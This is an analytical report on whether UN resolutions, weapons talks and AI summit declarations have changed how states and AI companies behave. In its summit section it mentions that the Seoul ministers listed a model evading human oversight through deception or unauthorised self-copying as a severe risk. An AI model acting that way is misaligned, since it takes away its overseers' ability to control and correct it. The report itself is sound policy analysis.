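The UN's 2007 guidelines mostly restated what the leading space agencies had already agreed on, so those agencies would probably have done much the same without them. The guidelines could change more in countries outside that group. Of the 17 countries with binding rules, seven have their own agency in the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC), and six others are members or associate members of ESA, which helped to found it. The other four are Australia, Djibouti, Liechtenstein and Nigeria. Liechtenstein's rules refer to the IADC's text and Djibouti's resemble the French regulation, so only Australia and Nigeria are likely cases of direct influence by the UN guidelines.

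This test is strict, because the UN endorsement may also have helped elsewhere. A minister in an ESA country could tell parliament that the whole world had accepted the principles in a bill, and a regulator could tell a company that its foreign competitors were supposed to meet the same standard. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured them.

The pattern of compliance suggests that any effect the guidelines had on operators was small. If endorsement had been enough, more satellites that started in high orbits should have complied soon after 2007, but a decade later most still did not. Compliance improved mainly through controlled re-entries of rocket stages and through constellations, whose owners need licences and have a commercial interest in clean orbits.

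The space agencies' 2002 rules deserve more of the credit, because they gave regulators a number to put in a licence. These rules were also voluntary and adopted by consensus, but only about a dozen agencies had to agree, and the engineers they sent were already trying to protect their own spacecraft.

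## Whether a majority vote achieves more than consensus

The 2007 debris guidelines let a state destroy a satellite when this is "necessary", an exception that every government with anti-satellite weapons could accept. Sponsors who want stricter wording can put a text to a vote in the General Assembly, where a few opponents cannot block it. If the consensus rule makes texts weak, texts passed by vote should be stricter. But states still have to comply with them, and those that vote against a text are often the ones whose conduct the sponsors want to change.

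### Satellite television and prior agreement

By the early 1970s engineers expected satellites to send television programmes directly into people's homes, bypassing national broadcasting authorities. The Soviet Union and many developing countries feared foreign propaganda and wanted a broadcaster's government to get the receiving country's agreement first. The United States and several West European governments thought this would legitimise censorship. The UN space committee, which had worked without votes since 1962, spent a decade on the problem and settled most of a draft text, but not whether to require prior agreement.

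Supporters then took their version to the Assembly, which adopted the principles on direct television broadcasting on 10 December 1982 by 107 votes to 13, with 13 abstentions. Under the principles, a state that plans or authorises a service aimed at another country "shall without delay notify" that country and consult it on request. The service may start only after this, and only "on the basis of agreements and/or arrangements" that respect international radio rules. The principles exempt signals that unavoidably spill over a border.

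The text was demanding, but 13 states opposed it, including the United States, Britain, Japan, West Germany, Italy and Luxembourg. The opponents included most of the countries likely to start such services soon. Canada and Sweden, which had tried to broker a compromise, abstained.

The countries that had opposed the principles went ahead without following them. From 1989 a Luxembourg company's Astra satellite carried commercial channels to viewers across Western Europe. That year the European Community required its members to let in one another's broadcasts if these complied with the law of the country they came from, which is nearly the opposite of the prior agreement the principles called for. In 1991 Star TV began broadcasting from Hong Kong to much of Asia without first getting the agreement of all the governments concerned. Qatar had not opposed the principles, but its neighbours had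 no veto over Al Jazeera when it opened in 1996. Governments that disliked foreign television acted on their own territory instead. China restricted private satellite dishes in 1993, and Iran banned them in 1995.

The same committee handled a similar dispute differently. Some developing countries had also wanted the right to refuse to let foreign satellites photograph their territory. They dropped the demand, which allowed the Assembly to adopt the 1986 remote-sensing principles by consensus. These principles were less demanding than the television principles, but compliance was greater and included the American law on access to images. This does not prove that the remote-sensing principles had more effect, since the United States had been sharing satellite images widely since the 1970s.

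### The resolution against destroying satellites

On 18 April 2022, five months after Russia blew up one of its own satellites, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would stop conducting destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. These missiles fly from Earth and hit a satellite without entering orbit. Nine other states, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, had made the same promise by 7 December 2022, when the Assembly adopted a resolution calling on all states to "commit not to conduct" such tests.

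The vote was 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, along with Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria. They objected that the text let the United States keep the missiles it had already tested, and that it ignored other weapons, such as lasers and armed satellites. India abstained. Of the four countries that have destroyed a satellite with a missile, only the United States, which had already stopped such tests, voted for the resolution.

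The resolution is stricter than the 2007 guideline because it has no exception for a "necessary" break-up. But it is narrow, since a state may still fire a missile at an empty point in space, or destroy a satellite if it can argue that this is not a test, as the United States did in 2008.

No state has destroyed a satellite with a missile since Russia did in November 2021. It is tempting to credit the resolution, but these tests were always rare. There were four in the 15 years from 2007 to 2021, or about 0.27 a year. If they occur at random at that rate, one would expect about 1.1 in the four years since the vote, and the chance of seeing none is

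e^(−1.07) ≈ 0.34.

So a gap this long would happen about a third of the time even if the resolution had no effect. There had already been an 11-year gap between such tests, from 2008 to 2019, when no resolution of this kind existed.

By the end of 2023 almost 40 states had made the pledge, including every member of the European Union. Most had no such missile to test, though the pledge may make it harder for some of them to develop one. Russia and China have not joined. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, a type of weapon the resolution does not cover.

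Majority voting also allows competing texts to pass, so each camp can now cite a majority for its own approach. In December 2025 the Assembly voted 123 to 52 for a resolution urging work on a draft space weapons treaty from China and Russia, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

### Eleven principles on autonomous weapons

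Once activated, autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose separate protocols restrict particular arms, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, and in 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles on these weapons.

| | Guiding principle |
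|---|---|
| (a) | International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies fully |
| (b) | Humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons |
| (c) | Interaction between people and machines should ensure that use of the weapons is lawful |
| (d) | States must ensure accountability, including through a human chain of command |
| (e) | States must determine whether a new weapon would be illegal |
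| (f) | States should consider safeguards against hacking, theft and proliferation |
| (g) | Developers should assess and reduce risks at each stage |
| (h) | States should consider how the technology could help them obey the law |
| (i) | Policymakers should not treat the technology as if it were human |
| (j) | Policies should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology |
| (k) | The convention is an appropriate place to deal with the subject |

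None of these principles forbids a weapon or specifies how much control a person must have over it. Principles (a), (d) and (e) largely restate existing duties, while the last three are about the debate and civilian technology. Pentagon policy had required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force since 2012, so the United States could accept the list without changing anything, which fits Underdal's law well.

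### Going round the convention

Austria and other states that wanted more turned to the General Assembly. The table gives the results of its plenary votes. The 2024 tally is from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024).

| Vote | For–against–abstaining | Who voted against | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | A report on states' views |
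| December 2024 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Talks in New York, open to all states |
| December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Completion of draft elements within the convention |

The votes show changes in states' positions that consensus would have hidden. The United States moved from support to opposition, while India opposed the first resolution, abstained on the second, and neither opposed nor abstained on the third. China abstained every time. Human Rights Watch's *killer robots un vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) notes that many of the states that did not support the 2024 resolution had been investing heavily in military AI.

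However, the sponsors used their majority cautiously. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) only notes the Secretary-General's calls for treaty negotiations. It asks the convention's parties to finish the elements they were already drafting, "with a view to future negotiations". A text this mild might have passed by consensus a few years earlier. The sponsors did not need 164 votes to pass it, so they probably kept it mild to attract wide support and avoid driving the military powers away.

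The states backing the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons could have asked for much more. JURIST cites the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which counts 98 states that support or are open to negotiating a binding agreement. No state has a veto in the Assembly, and in 2016 it voted to open negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons despite the opposition of most nuclear-armed states. It has not done the same for autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a further resolution in the autumn of 2026.

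### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's expert group had worked since 2023 on possible elements of an agreement. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries accepted a text that defines autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). At the convention's review conference in Geneva two months later, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a legally binding protocol.

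*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes in detail what happened to the proposal. Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, but the proposal's successive wordings are informative whether or not one supports a treaty.

| Time | What the draft asked governments to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
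| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that puzzled delegates |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States preferred voluntary norms. The final decision gives the expert group until the end of 2028 to write a text, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

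The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate, while Switzerland, which presided, called the result a significant step forward. A diplomat quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* said that a protocol "at least" remained possible. The group's new task goes slightly further than its old one, because it is now to draft a whole instrument rather than only elements of one. But the decision does not call for any government to change its weapons or how it uses them. Activists cited in Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones able to strike on their own are already in use in a few conflicts, though not widely.

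If the conference had been able to vote, roughly 100 states could have opened negotiations on a protocol. But Russia, Israel and the United States could have declined to join it, as the United States could have done with the biological weapons protocol.

### Treaties that began without the great powers

The treaty banning nuclear weapons is the best example for the view that states ignore what they voted against. It came out of the General Assembly's 2016 vote and had 74 parties by October 2025, according to the United Nations. None of them has nuclear weapons. The treaty may have strengthened opposition to such weapons elsewhere, but it has not removed any warheads.

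Supporters of majority decisions point to landmines and cluster munitions. In May 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, working by consensus, agreed to restrict antipersonnel mines but not to ban them. That October Canada invited willing governments to write a ban within about a year. In December the UN General Assembly urged states to pursue one, by 155 votes to none, with 10 abstentions. The rules for the final negotiations, held in Oslo in 1997, allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for changes, including an exception for Korea, but could neither win them nor block the treaty.

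The ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, came about in a similar way. After the convention's parties failed to agree on negotiations in November 2006, Norway started separate talks, and 107 states adopted the ban in Dublin in May 2008.

Both bans changed what their members did. Parties to the mine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. By the end of 2023, members of the cluster munitions treaty had destroyed all their declared stocks, nearly 1.5 million weapons. Some of these governments gave up weapons they had wanted to keep. Britain argued for an exception for some of its cluster munitions until the last days of the Dublin negotiations, then gave way, and finished destroying its stockpile in 2013.

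The treaties may also have affected countries that did not join them. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, stopped producing them in 2016 after orders fell and political opposition grew. But the United States still sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved sending it antipersonnel mines in 2024. Russia, which belongs to neither treaty, has used both weapons extensively in Ukraine.

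Russia's refusal to join has also made other countries less willing to stay in these treaties. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia. On 1 December 2025 the Assembly urged every state to join that treaty, by 159 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions. The three Baltic states' withdrawals took effect later that month. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March.

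These examples are weaker evidence for voting in the Assembly than they first appear. The 1996 resolution helped show support for a mine ban, but Canada had already started the process, and no Assembly vote created the cluster munitions ban. In both successes, willing states left a forum where others could block them and then accepted binding duties. When states use an Assembly resolution to ask Russia to stop something, the resolution has no similar effect on them unless they also have something to give up.

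A treaty on autonomous weapons among willing states could restrain its members in this way and might influence arms makers. But it would probably be harder to extend than the mine ban. Major armies could accept the loss of antipersonnel mines, but many now regard autonomous drones as central to future wars. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but they couldn't tell by looking at a drone whether a software update had removed the need for a human to approve its attacks.

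### Why votes and consensus are hard to compare

There is no good evidence in any of the three voting cases that a state changed its conduct because of a resolution it had refused to support. This shows that winning a vote does not guarantee results, but it does not show that consensus would have worked better. The consensus texts available at the time did not restrain the same states either. The 2007 guidelines did not stop Russia's satellite test, and the eleven principles left armies free to develop autonomous weapons.

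Three cases are too few to estimate how often votes succeed, especially since governments choose a vote when they already disagree. Suppose that texts on easy subjects change conduct half the time and texts on contested subjects one time in ten, regardless of how states adopt them. If the easy texts pass by consensus and the contested ones go to a vote, consensus will look five times as effective, even though the procedure makes no difference.

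The recent rise in voting offers a way to reduce this bias, because the United States now forces votes on texts that almost everyone else supports. In 2025 the First Committee voted on 49 of its 63 texts. In October 2026 it approved a resolution on illegal trade in small arms by 178 votes to 1, with the United States against, according to 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026). The resolution had passed without a vote every year from 2022 to 2025. Researchers could check whether the 178 supporters' arms controls, reports and funding change now that the text has lost its consensus. If these don't change, the procedure probably matters less than both its critics and its defenders think.

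## What the UN's AI resolutions have changed

Governments adopted five general texts on artificial intelligence without a vote between 2021 and 2025. In November 2026 a UN committee approved another by a divided vote. The earlier texts quickly led to new institutions at the UN, but there is much less evidence that they changed anything outside it.

### What the five texts ask for

The UN's earliest AI resolution was the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which members of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2021. The United States led the negotiations on the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which passed in March of that year. China led the negotiations on the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of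 artificial intelligence* (2024), which passed in July.

In September 2024 governments agreed on a Global Digital Compact, an annex to a wider declaration, the Pact for the Future. Its section on AI, reproduced in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, committed them to creating a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created both through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, and made the Dialogue a yearly meeting.

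| Text | Strongest wording | What it asks of companies |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation, November 2021 | AI "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes" | Check for harm to human rights |
| US-led resolution, March 2024 | "refrain from or cease" using AI that cannot comply with human rights law | Obey existing law and follow UN principles on business and human rights |
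| Chinese-led resolution, July 2024 | "Calls upon" states to cooperate and remove obstacles to access | Help poorer countries to build skills |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | "Establish" a panel and "initiate" a dialogue | Endorse the Compact and consider giving money |
| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | "Establishes" both bodies and "requires" candidates for the panel to disclose conflicts of interest | Donate |

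The March 2024 resolution comes closest to a prohibition. Its "refrain from or cease" clause also covers systems that pose "undue risks" to human rights, and civil society groups strongly commended it in a joint statement, ARTICLE 19's *UN*. But the clause applies to the use of AI, not its development. Governments already have to obey the human rights law that applies to them, and the resolution does not specify who decides when a risk is undue.

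The same resolution lists 17 further measures, including evaluating and testing systems before deployment. Such testing would matter a great deal for the most capable models. However, the list opens by encouraging states to act "where appropriate" and in line with their national priorities, so a government that does nothing can still claim to follow it.

None of the five texts limits how capable a model may be or sets conditions for releasing one. The Assembly's texts also leave out military uses, which governments discuss in separate talks, such as those on autonomous weapons. The omission is large because an army and a hospital can use the same general-purpose model. UNESCO's recommendation goes slightly further and includes a sentence against leaving life-and-death decisions to AI.

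The Chinese-led resolution had more than 140 sponsors and American support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. It calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. Yet when it passed, China's ambassador was complaining about an American plan to restrict investment in Chinese AI companies, and the US Treasury issued the final rule that October. The resolution gave China little basis for objecting, because it encourages states to transfer technology only "on mutually agreed terms", and a country that refuses to share can say it has complied.

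### How the wording changed in negotiation

The Compact's goal for AI grew weaker during the negotiations, as Underdal's law predicts. In the first draft, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, the goal was to "Govern emerging technologies, including Artificial Intelligence, for humanity". In the next version, also on Digital Watch, it was to "Strengthen international governance" of these technologies. In the final text, it was to "Enhance" international governance of AI alone. Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking Global Digital Compact* describes the wording as increasingly vague, for the sake of broad consensus.

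Close observers feared that governments would not adopt the Global Digital Compact at all, according to Tech Policy Press' *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact*. On the day of adoption, Russia proposed an amendment against UN intervention in states' domestic affairs to the Pact for the Future, which includes the Compact. The General Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment, and then adopted the Pact without a vote. Russia dissociated itself from the result.

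The drafts of resolution 79/325 fit the prediction less well. The table compares the second draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), with the text that passed about two months later.

| Subject | Second draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | Encourages candidates to disclose them | Requires candidates to disclose them |
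| Members from one country or employer | No limit | At most two |
| Donations | Voluntary | Voluntary, and made public |
| Preparation for the 2027 review of the Compact | A chapter on AI governance | Talks "to agree on common understandings" |
| Future of the two bodies | The Assembly "shall" review them in 2027 | It "may" consider whether they continue |
| Military AI | Mentioned only in describing the Compact | Outside the scope of the resolution and of both bodies' work |

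The first four changes made the text stricter or more ambitious, even though any state could have broken the consensus. But most of them restrict scientists and donors without requiring governments to give anything up. The exclusion of military AI protects something governments care about. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* dates the first explicit version of this exclusion to 24 June 2025. By the fourth draft, in July, the UN text applied it to all activities of the panel and the Dialogue.

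### The scientific panel

The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. The European Union's speaker said the outcome "sends a strong signal to the world" that the UN remained relevant, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Iraq, speaking for a large group of developing countries, warned others not to mistake the group's flexibility for a retreat from its priorities.

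The United States let the resolution pass, but a month later the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that Washington rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

The disagreement became visible when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members. The Secretary-General recommended a list after an open call, and in February 2026 the Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with two abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. Russia, China and most American allies voted in favour.

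Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Their yearly report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so members can describe a danger but should not tell governments how to respond. The panel also has to synthesise existing research, so it has no mandate to test models or demand information from the companies that make them.

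The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The report's central warning is that "current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities". It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to regulate AI well but may be too late to act once the evidence is clear.

The panel exists because of the resolution, but so far nobody has shown that a government changed a policy because of the panel's report. Governments that wanted a scientific warning about AI already had one before the panel met. The *International AI Safety Report*, a similar assessment chaired by Bengio, had come out of the AI summits. The panel's main advantage is that its members come from every UN region, which may make its findings harder for developing countries to dismiss as the view of a few rich states.

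### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than a week after the panel's report appeared. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. Many of these states have no place in smaller forums such as the G7, so broad participation was the meeting's clearest achievement.

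The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance produced no agreement on rules, and the resolution that created it had not asked for one. The two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, only had to write a summary. They released it in September and noted that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) describes general calls for cooperation, human rights and better access to the technology, but no new commitments.

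The participants' written statements differed widely. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to respect international human rights law, while Japan, Türkiye and the main group of developing countries did not mention human rights. According to EJIL: Talk!, the statements also contained little about where governments might deal with AI as a threat to peace or security. Its contributors found that wider access to AI was the only theme likely to produce commitments. Access is a worthwhile subject, but agreement on it would not make the most capable models safer.

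Governments now talk about AI more. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that 128 of 194 delegations raised it in their speeches that September, up from five in 2022. More of them mentioned AI than climate change. The UN's resolutions account for little of this increase, because OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the 2022 debate.

### National laws and UNESCO's assessments

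UNESCO's recommendation is the most likely to have influenced national policy, because the agency works on it with individual governments. Its questionnaire, the Readiness Assessment Methodology, covers a country's laws, research, education, economy and technical infrastructure. Officials and local experts use it to find gaps and recommend changes.

By 2025 UNESCO counted more than 70 countries as taking part, including some that had started the assessment but not finished it. As with the returns on biological laboratories, a government may learn something useful from completing the assessment, but completing it does not show that anything changed afterwards.

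Chile is the clearest case of policy change after UNESCO's AI assessment, which it was one of the first countries to complete. In May 2024 its government published a revised AI policy and sent Congress a bill to regulate AI. UNESCO presented both as following its recommendation. But the bill sorts AI systems by risk and would ban the riskiest, as the European Union's AI Act does, so UNESCO's recommendation was evidently not its only source. UNESCO probably affected the timing and some of the content, but Chile has close ties to Europe and might well have written a similar bill anyway.

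No enacted AI statute is known to be based on any of the Assembly's resolutions, and the dates rule out the most obvious candidates. The European Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024, eight days before the Assembly adopted its first AI resolution. Council of Europe negotiators finished the text of the first binding AI treaty on 14 March. UNESCO's stand against social scoring also came seven months after the European Commission had proposed banning it. Officials in these bodies followed one another's drafts, so the texts may still have influenced one another.

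The sentence on mass surveillance in UNESCO's recommendation is a harder test, because some governments value that use of AI highly. China and Russia accepted the recommendation but have continued to use facial recognition on a large scale, and no government is known to have shut down a surveillance programme because of it. The United States was outside UNESCO in 2021, rejoined in 2023, and announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026. This intermittent membership limits what the agency can do in the country with the most leading AI companies.

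The Chinese-led resolution has mainly produced meetings. China and Zambia hosted one at the UN (UN Web TV, *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*) and formed a group of states to promote AI capacity-building. In response to the Compact, the Secretary-General published a report on how voluntary contributions could pay for training and computing in poorer countries. But money is still short. In November 2026 Zambia's delegate said developing countries had no secured resources even to take a meaningful part in the next Global Dialogue.

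### What AI developers have done

There is no public evidence that any AI developer has trained, tested or released a model differently because of the UN's AI resolutions. Several of the largest developers test their models for dangerous abilities, as the March 2024 resolution encourages, but this is not an effect of the resolution, because they had already promised the US government in July 2023 that they would do so.

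This is unsurprising, because companies can follow the resolutions by doing very little. A developer can satisfy the March 2024 resolution by obeying laws that already apply to it and following business principles that the UN's Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the July 2024 resolution it might offer training courses, and under resolution 79/325 it might help delegates from poor countries with their travel costs. A company could do all of this and still release a model that helps people make weapons.

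The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the Assembly adopted in 1948 by 48 votes to none with eight abstentions, has had a clearer effect on AI development than the recent AI resolutions. In May 2023 the American developer Anthropic published a list of principles it was using to train its Claude models, some of them based on the declaration. The UN had not asked it to do this. Anthropic needed short statements of widely shared values that a model could apply when comparing two answers, and the declaration contained them. The recent resolutions contain few sentences that could be used this way, because they mostly make qualified requests to governments.

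### How consensus broke down

The November 2026 vote followed more than a year of growing disagreement. The United States had opposed the panel's appointment and had also voted against the Second Committee's 2025 text on digital technology for development. Only Argentina joined it in voting against that text, according to a UN General Assembly voting list.

The new draft came from Russia. Its co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, according to the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ (*Зампостпреда при ООН*, 2026). By contrast, more than 120 other states backed the American text of March 2024 (UN News, 2024). The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss AI for development, and it addresses support for the panel and the Dialogue. Like the earlier resolutions, it excludes military uses.

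The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions according to the UN's press release and 42 according to the Russian newspaper. On the UN's figures, only 43 percent of participating states voted in favour.

| State or group | Position | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | For | The draft does not duplicate existing processes |
| Cuba | For | Developing countries need a real role in making AI and its rules |
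| Mexico | For | Supported it, but wanted respect for the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue |
| Zambia | Abstained | No secured funds for poorer countries to take part |
| United States | Against | The draft favours particular technologies and approaches |
| European Union | Against | It departs from an earlier commitment and tries to influence a separate UN process too early |
| Canada, Australia and New Zealand | Against | Mainly procedural |

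EconoTimes reported these reasons. Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay also voted no. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, instead attributed the opposition to Western states using tricks to delay important decisions. He said the draft's supporters wanted a digital future without "diktat" from a few countries and corporations.

The Second Committee now votes on nearly everything, and the United States usually objects almost alone. This time, the EU and many other US allies sided with it, including some that had spent years supporting the UN's work on AI.

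Very little of the opposition seems to have concerned how to make AI safe. The draft says that human rights must be respected, protected and promoted throughout the life cycle of AI systems, according to a sentence quoted in Коммерсантъ. This is almost word for word what the American-led resolution said in 2024, yet the United States voted against the draft when Russia led the negotiations. The sponsor, the timing and the UN's role evidently mattered more than the shared vocabulary, which defenders of voluntary texts hope will become a habit.

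The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December 2026. Since the committee includes every member state, the draft will probably pass in the Assembly too, though states that abstained could change the margin. Neither outcome would abolish the panel or the Dialogue, which resolution 79/325 established. The split is a worse sign for the second Dialogue, where governments are meant to reach agreement.

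### Whether two years is too short a test

Defenders of the UN texts can fairly argue that it is too soon to look for results. The first Assembly resolution on AI is less than three years old, and the Assembly appointed the panel's members only in February 2026. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, consider resolution 79/325 better designed than most because it gives its new bodies explicit mandates, timelines and tasks, but say its impact will depend on money and political will. The resolution provides for the panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources", and the UN's digital office, which supports them, relies heavily on voluntary donations.

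Earlier cases give some idea of how long changes may take. The table's last column starts from the first AI resolution in March 2024, except in the climate row, where it starts from the creation of the AI panel in August 2025.

| Earlier text | Later result | Time taken | Same interval for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space declaration, 1963 | Assembly approves the Outer Space Treaty | 3 years | March 2027 |
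| First driftnet resolution, 1989 | Asian fleets stop using large driftnets | 3 years | March 2027 |
| Assembly endorses the UN climate panel, 1988 | Governments adopt the first climate treaty | 3.5 years | Early 2029 |
| Request to report space launches, 1961 | Reporting becomes a treaty duty | 15 years | About 2039 |

The space and driftnet resolutions, which brought the fastest results, are poor guides to AI. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted a space treaty in 1966, and the United States threatened trade sanctions over driftnet fishing. On AI, the American government opposes a larger role for the UN, and nobody is threatening sanctions to enforce the General Assembly's resolutions. The climate case is closer, because it also began with a scientific panel. But the 1992 climate treaty did not bind countries to limit emissions, and rich countries accepted binding limits only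 in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, nine years after the panel was created. The UN created its AI panel in 2025, so the same interval would end in 2034.

If the defence is right, some results should appear well before then. The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have to hold talks on common understandings beforehand. The Center on International Cooperation expects the Assembly to review the Compact in September 2027. By then, there should be agreed wording that goes beyond the 2024 texts and a decision to continue the panel. By about 2029, several national laws or licensing rules should cite the panel's findings or a UN text, and drafting records should show that the citation made a difference.

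Delay does more harm with AI than it did with launch reports. Mishra and Manger, writing in September 2025, called the wait until the first Dialogue "an eternity in AI timelines". The panel has also warned that clear evidence may arrive too late, which would make the problem worse. Its members' terms end in early 2029, and resolution 79/325 does not require the Assembly to decide in 2027 whether the panel should continue.

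## What AI summit declarations and company commitments have changed

The UN's AI resolutions place few demands on the companies that build the most capable models, usually called frontier AI. A separate series of international summits initially focused on those models, and the companies made promises at the second summit. Unlike at the General Assembly, a host government negotiates a declaration and then lists the countries that accept it, so a government that dislikes the text can stay off the list without stopping others from accepting it.

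### Four summits and their wording on severe risk

The first AI summit met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced a short leaders' declaration and a longer ministers' statement, both reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The wording and signatories of the later texts come from Prime Minister of Canada (2025) for Paris and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) for New Delhi. The European Union accepted all five texts.

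| Text | Countries | US | UK | China | What it says about severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Catastrophic harm is possible |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 10 | Yes | Yes | No | Notes the companies' safety commitments |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 | Yes | Yes | No | Describes severe risks and plans thresholds for them |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 | No | No | Yes | Notes the earlier voluntary commitments |
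| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing beyond "potential security aspects" |

The Seoul ministers went furthest. They named two abilities that could make a model's risks severe: helping non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deception or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds for severe risk and have proposals ready before the Paris summit. About as many countries joined as at Bletchley, since Brazil, China and Ireland dropped out while Mexico and New Zealand were added. China attended the session but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

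Britain and the United States did not sign the Paris text, although it said much less about severe risk than the earlier text they had accepted. Britain complained that it did not deal enough with national security, and Twycross (2025), a British minister, repeated that explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. The United States gave no official reason, but at the summit Vice President JD Vance spoke against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". Law Gazette concluded that the two had refused "apparently for contrary reasons". If so, no single change of wording would have persuaded both to sign.

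Britain's explanation for refusing to sign looks incomplete, because a year later the government endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention national security either. Even at the time of the refusal, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

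The New Delhi text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "safety". Fortune (2026) counted 88 endorsing countries and organisations when the text was released, and the Indian ministry's list has since grown to 92, including Russia.

From Seoul onwards, the lists of signatories grew and the wording on severe risk shrank, much as one would expect from a trade-off between breadth and depth. Bletchley fits this pattern less well, since it had the most alarming language and both the United States and China signed it. But it set no limits, so signing it required little of them. The two countries have never both supported a summit text that plans thresholds for severe risk.

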